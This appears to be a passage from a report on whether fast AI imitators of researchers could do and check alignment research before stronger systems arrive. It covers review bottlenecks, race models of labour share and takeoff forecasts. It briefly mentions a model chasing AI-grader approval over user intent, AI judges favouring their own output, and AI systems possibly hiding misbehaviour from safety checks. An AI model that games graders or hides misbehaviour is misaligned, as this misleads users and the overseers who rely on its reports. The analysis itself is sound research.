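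The paper gives several reasons why these errors could be harder to find in AI work than in human work. An agent may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Training for approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews new models, describes a related problem in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

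Developers might train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. But they would need some way to tell whether it had. They might instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AIs argue about it until they reach a point that a person can settle. According to the paper, present methods of this kind are probably not enough, because some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge and nobody has a good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

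### Easy research as a way into the hard kind

Carlsmith responds to worries about evaluation by arguing that some alignment research is easy to check and can help with the rest. The work Chen's agents did to reduce the ten faults is easy to check, but fixing more such faults would not by itself make anyone better at judging theories.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes experiments to test ways of reviewing research. In one, a team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. The experimenters know where the errors are, so they can measure which review methods work. In another, non-experts judge work that an expert can easily check, to see which kinds of assistance bring their verdicts closer to the expert's. Sped-up imitators could run many experiments like these, and the results would show how much to trust a review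 method on the kinds of errors people had thought to plant. Neither experiment would test for mistakes that every expert shares.

One objection in the comments under Carlsmith's essay is that research into making AI more capable gets firmer feedback than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same comparison. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance, change the training and repeat, whereas alignment researchers can measure what they care about only indirectly.

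Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results. Their agents could test hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. More serious failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs. If each trial took three days, one copy could run only about 60 in sequence during a six-month interim.

The objection suggests that capability would probably advance faster than alignment if a developer split its copies equally between them, though it doesn't show that automated alignment research would fail. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about their relative speed in 2013 because he thought safety work was harder to do in parallel. The argument from feedback is easier to accept because it doesn't assume that alignment work includes chains of thought that take decades.

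### Research-years that someone has checked

The supply estimates count all the work that copies could do, but that work helps people align a stronger system only if they have good reason to trust it. For the ten measurable faults, a computer did most of the checking and could have checked far more work. Reviewers would need to check conceptual research and overall safety verdicts.

If 1,000 people reviewed full-time for a six-month interim, they would spend 500 research-years on review. If all the copies in the middle case worked on alignment, they would produce 2.5 million research-years of work, so each hour of review would have to cover 5,000 hours of work, or two and a half research-years. In the low case, it would have to cover 50 hours. Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert took days to thoroughly review one agent's paper.

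If a reviewer could reliably check a 40-hour week of research in an hour, the 1,000 people could approve 20,000 research-years. This is less than 1 percent of the middle case, but it would take those people 20 years to produce that much themselves. Checking a result is often easier than discovering it, so the copies could have a large advantage over human researchers even with a severe shortage of reviewers.

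Review also takes time out of long chains. If copies stop for a review that takes a fraction d of a calendar year after each research-year of progress, then

serial years available = interim ÷ (1/s + d)

The table uses a six-month interim and a one-week review.

| Speed-up | Serial years without review | Serial years with a one-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.7 |
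| 450 | 225 | 23 |

With weekly reviews, even infinitely fast copies could complete only 26 serial years of work. They could keep working while they waited for each review, but at a speed-up of 450 they would do more than eight years of further work in that week, and might have to throw most of it away if the reviewer found a mistake.

### Copies as reviewers

Developers would be tempted to have copies do the reviewing too. Imitators would have one advantage over present agents here, because a human-level imitator of a researcher in Baig's study should judge proposals about as well as that researcher does, regardless of how Fable 5 scored.

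There is little evidence on whether developers could build such an imitator. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements and asked them to predict new ones. The examples helped some models but not others. The models often relied on crude rules, such as going by which techniques a researcher tended to like. However, they saw the examples only in the prompt, and training on thousands of judgements might work better.

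A faithful imitator would also avoid some of the errors that make research by AIs hard to check. It would make the kinds of mistakes people make, which human reviewers know to look for, and nobody would have trained it to win their approval. The person it imitates should be able to follow its arguments, at least at first. But after 12 serial years among other copies, it might use concepts that no human reviewer had learned.

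Shared errors would be a worse problem for imitators of one person than for a human team, because the copies would all find that person's assumptions natural and might approve one another's papers too easily. Present models already show a similar tendency, since AI judges prefer their own output. That was one of only three findings, out of the 50 that Queen and Zou retested, that had grown stronger in newer models.

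Using imitators of several people would help, especially if they included Bob's critics. The imitators could also follow the procedure in Baig and colleagues, where discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. People spent two and a half hours scoring and discussing each batch of 15 proposals, so imitators that thought 25 times as fast would need six minutes.

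A varied panel would still miss a mistake shared by everyone its members imitate. Imitators of the leading physicists of 1880 would have criticised one another's work on many points, but they would probably have approved a paper that assumed the aether. Developers could look for weaknesses like this by having imitators judge research projects that finished after the imitators' training data ended, then comparing the verdicts with how the projects turned out. Few projects in conceptual alignment research could be used for this test, because most of the field's questions are still unsettled.

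## How long the interim lasts and how much labour alignment gets

Most of the estimates so far assumed a six-month interim. But imitators of AI researchers could also work on building stronger systems, and the interim ends when someone builds one. A speed-up that gives alignment research more serial years per month may therefore also shorten the interim.

### A race between two projects

A simple model, which is this report's own, shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose alignment needs A research-years of work and the first stronger system needs C. The copies together supply R research-years per calendar year, and the developer gives a share x of them to alignment and the rest to the stronger system. Then

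time to finish alignment = A ÷ (xR)

time to build the stronger system = C ÷ ((1 − x)R)

and alignment finishes first only if

x > A ÷ (A + C)

R cancels out, so the share of labour alignment needs doesn't depend on how many copies there are or how fast they run. If A is 1,000, the total in Soares's toy model, and C is 3,000, alignment needs more than 25 percent of the labour.

| Share on alignment | Alignment, at R = 1,000 | Stronger system, at R = 1,000 | Alignment, at R = 10,000 | Stronger system, at R = 10,000 |
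|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 years | 3.2 years | 2 years | 3.8 months |
| 25 percent | 4 years | 4 years | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 40 percent | 2.5 years | 5 years | 3 months | 6 months |

A developer that gives alignment 5 percent of its labour finishes the alignment work in time only if the stronger system takes more than 19 times as much work. Any alignment work people finish before the interim lowers the share needed. If they had already done half of the 1,000 research-years, about 14 percent of labour would be enough.

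In the middle case estimated earlier, R is 5 million, and both projects finish in about seven hours under the model. That is absurd, because both projects include steps that must happen in order and experiments that take time. Once the model includes these, the speed of the copies can matter a great deal.

### Where the cancellation fails

Suppose that, at human speed, alignment takes 25 years of steps that must be done one after another, building the stronger system takes 10, and there are enough copies to do all the other work in parallel. At a speed-up of 50, the stronger system is ready after 2.4 months and alignment after six. A greater speed-up shortens both times by the same factor, so alignment still finishes last. Moving copies to alignment helps only if it leaves too few to build the stronger system on schedule. Otherwise, the developer has to hold the stronger system back for 3.6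 months until alignment is ready.

Clock-bound work can favour either project. The next table shows the smallest share of labour with which alignment still finishes first when one of the projects also needs a three-month training run. A stays at 1,000 and C at 3,000.

| | R = 1,000 | R = 20,000 | R = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project has to wait | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
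| Only the stronger system needs the run | 24 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Only alignment needs the run | 26 percent | 56 percent | 94 percent |

Fast copies therefore help alignment if alignment research is mostly conceptual, because theory doesn't need the long training run that a stronger system probably will. They hurt alignment if its researchers have to wait for large experiments while other copies improve existing models without retraining them. If both projects need the same three-month run, the share returns to 25 percent.

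Alignment may also gain less from automation because its results are harder to check. If AI speeds up alignment by a factor a and work on the stronger system by a factor c, alignment needs a share of more than

(A/a) ÷ (A/a + C/c)

With a = 5 and c = 25, this is 62.5 percent instead of 25. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. One of their reasons is that AI systems may try to hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether safety was improving.

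The parallelization penalty makes any difference in size between the projects matter more. With an exponent of λ, alignment finishes first when

x ÷ (1 − x) > (A/C)^(1/λ)

The share of labour that alignment needs falls from 25 percent to 17 percent at λ = 0.7, and to 2.5 percent at λ = 0.3, because a large team barely slows down when it loses copies. But if alignment were the larger project, with A three times C, it would need 75 percent of the labour without a penalty and 97.5 percent at λ = 0.3.

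### How soon stronger systems might follow

Most forecasts of the interim concern AI systems that automate AI research, whether or not they imitate humans. They are most useful here as estimates of how long a developer would need to get from human-level AI researchers to stronger systems.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is one of the most detailed forecasts. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, and how much AI would speed up progress at each milestone. It then simulates when each milestone would be reached.

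| Milestone | Median date | Time humans alone would need to reach the next one | Pace of software progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

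The dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training doesn't grow. The superhuman AI researcher is the closest match to a fleet of fast imitators. It is as good as the best human AI researcher and works 30 times as fast, and the company has 30 copies of it for every human researcher. A vastly better successor follows about four months later. The 19 years of progress needed would take nine months at 25 times the human pace, but the pace rises towards 250 times along the way.

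In four months, copies with a speed-up of 25 would get about eight serial years of work. Strictly, the interim would be even shorter, because the first stronger system need not be vastly better than the people imitated. But the uncertainty is enormous. The 80 percent interval for the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and the one for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

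A company with 1,000 researchers would do 19,000 research-years of work in those 19 years, which gives a rough value for C. By the simple model, alignment would need 5 percent of the labour if it takes 1,000 research-years, but 96 percent if it takes 500,000, the size of an Apollo-scale project. Disagreement about the size of the alignment problem therefore matters far more here than the exact speed of the copies.

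Forethought reached a similar conclusion by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Improvements get harder to find, but better AI also supplies more research, and Forethought's 2025 analysis found that the second effect probably outweighs the first. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without new chips. Training each new generation could itself take months, but Forethought thinks better algorithms could shorten the training runs over time.

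In a follow-up later that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions.

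Experts don't agree that progress would accelerate at all. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They describe four ways in which automation might go:

- AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
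- AI takes over the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- AI automates some tasks, and the remaining ones limit the overall pace.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if progress is very fast.

Developers would have the least time to use imitators in the first of these cases. In the second, a developer might have plenty of human-level researchers for years before anyone built something stronger, which is close to ideal for alignment. In the third and fourth, AI might never reach human level at the tasks that alignment most needs.

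Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. People who expect fast progress blame a model's failure at a simple task on its software tools and expect a quick fix, while people who expect slow progress say that any newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and check. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that AI's improvement of itself will lead to an intelligence explosion.

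### What forecasters have revised

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, has changed its forecasts several times, not always in the same direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts more weight on research taste and gives a slower median path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the median case, if only taste kept improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. Lifland's overall forecast was a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and 60 percent within three years.

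Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's one-year rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an August revision, changed the expected dates only slightly but gave a lower chance of very fast progress. The earlier model had left out the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new algorithm, which made the interim look too short. Halstead suspected that the revised model still left out other steps that have to happen in order, so in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and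 AI at least as good as top experts at nearly everything.

In November the expected dates moved sharply closer. METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the pace has risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

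Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better than top experts will arrive before 2028. If both milestones fall between November 2026 and the end of 2027, the gap between them can't be much more than a year.

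Others expect the interim to last longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

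The earlier dates also leave less time to build a usable imitator. If agents trained by reinforcement learning automate AI research first, there may be no interim.

### Whether developers would spend the labour on alignment

Most human researchers at AI companies work on making AI more capable. If a company would have good reason to put most of its human-level AIs on alignment, it ought to have a similar reason to put most of its human researchers on alignment now. Companies reply that they have to keep up with competitors. But the first company to have human-level AIs will probably be only a few months ahead of the second, so it could give the same reason then, and keep giving it until its systems were dangerous.

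A company could answer that it should change priorities later, because today's models are far from dangerous and human-level AI would be close to it. This plan is coherent, but outsiders have little reason to believe a company will follow it if it won't move some of its resources now. Toner and colleagues expect competition to make developers automate their research as fast as they can, even if they don't want to lose oversight of it.

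Few people work on alignment, perhaps partly because few are good at it. But a company with a good imitator of one alignment researcher could run 100,000 copies without hiring anyone. The share of labour given to alignment would then depend almost entirely on what the company wanted. If the parallelization penalty is severe (λ = 0.3), moving half the copies off capabilities work would slow that work by only 19 percent. At λ = 0.7, it would slow it by 38 percent.

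Alignment may not need most of the labour. A company that always gave alignment 5 percent of its labour would still give it more capable researchers as its models improved, at the same time as the problem became harder. Whether 5 percent is enough depends on the ratio of C to A, which nobody knows.

Developers have said that they plan to use AI for alignment, but they have seldom said how much. OpenAI was unusually specific in 2023, when it promised the team under Leike and Sutskever 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later. OpenAI now aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that goal doesn't include a set share for alignment.

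Current figures on safety's share of staff or computing power are hard to find. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how automation affects AI research, including whether it raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. They recommend that companies compare the two through staff surveys and tests on both kinds of research. They also want companies to track their researcher numbers and how they use their computing power, and suggest that outside groups start estimating both from public sources. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell what value of x developers have chosen, or whether alignment is keeping up with other AI research as the work speeds up.

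A developer could also stop work on stronger systems as soon as it had good imitators. If its closest rival were three months behind and couldn't build a stronger system without imitators of its own, the developer would have at least three months. In the middle case, three months amounts to 6.25 serial years and 1.25 million research-years, all of which could go to alignment. The speed-up no longer cancels, because the rival's delay is a fixed length of calendar time and faster copies get more done in that time.

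An agreement among developers to delay stronger systems would also lengthen the interim. At a speed-up of 25, each extra month would add about two serial years of research. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by the time they expect one to exist.
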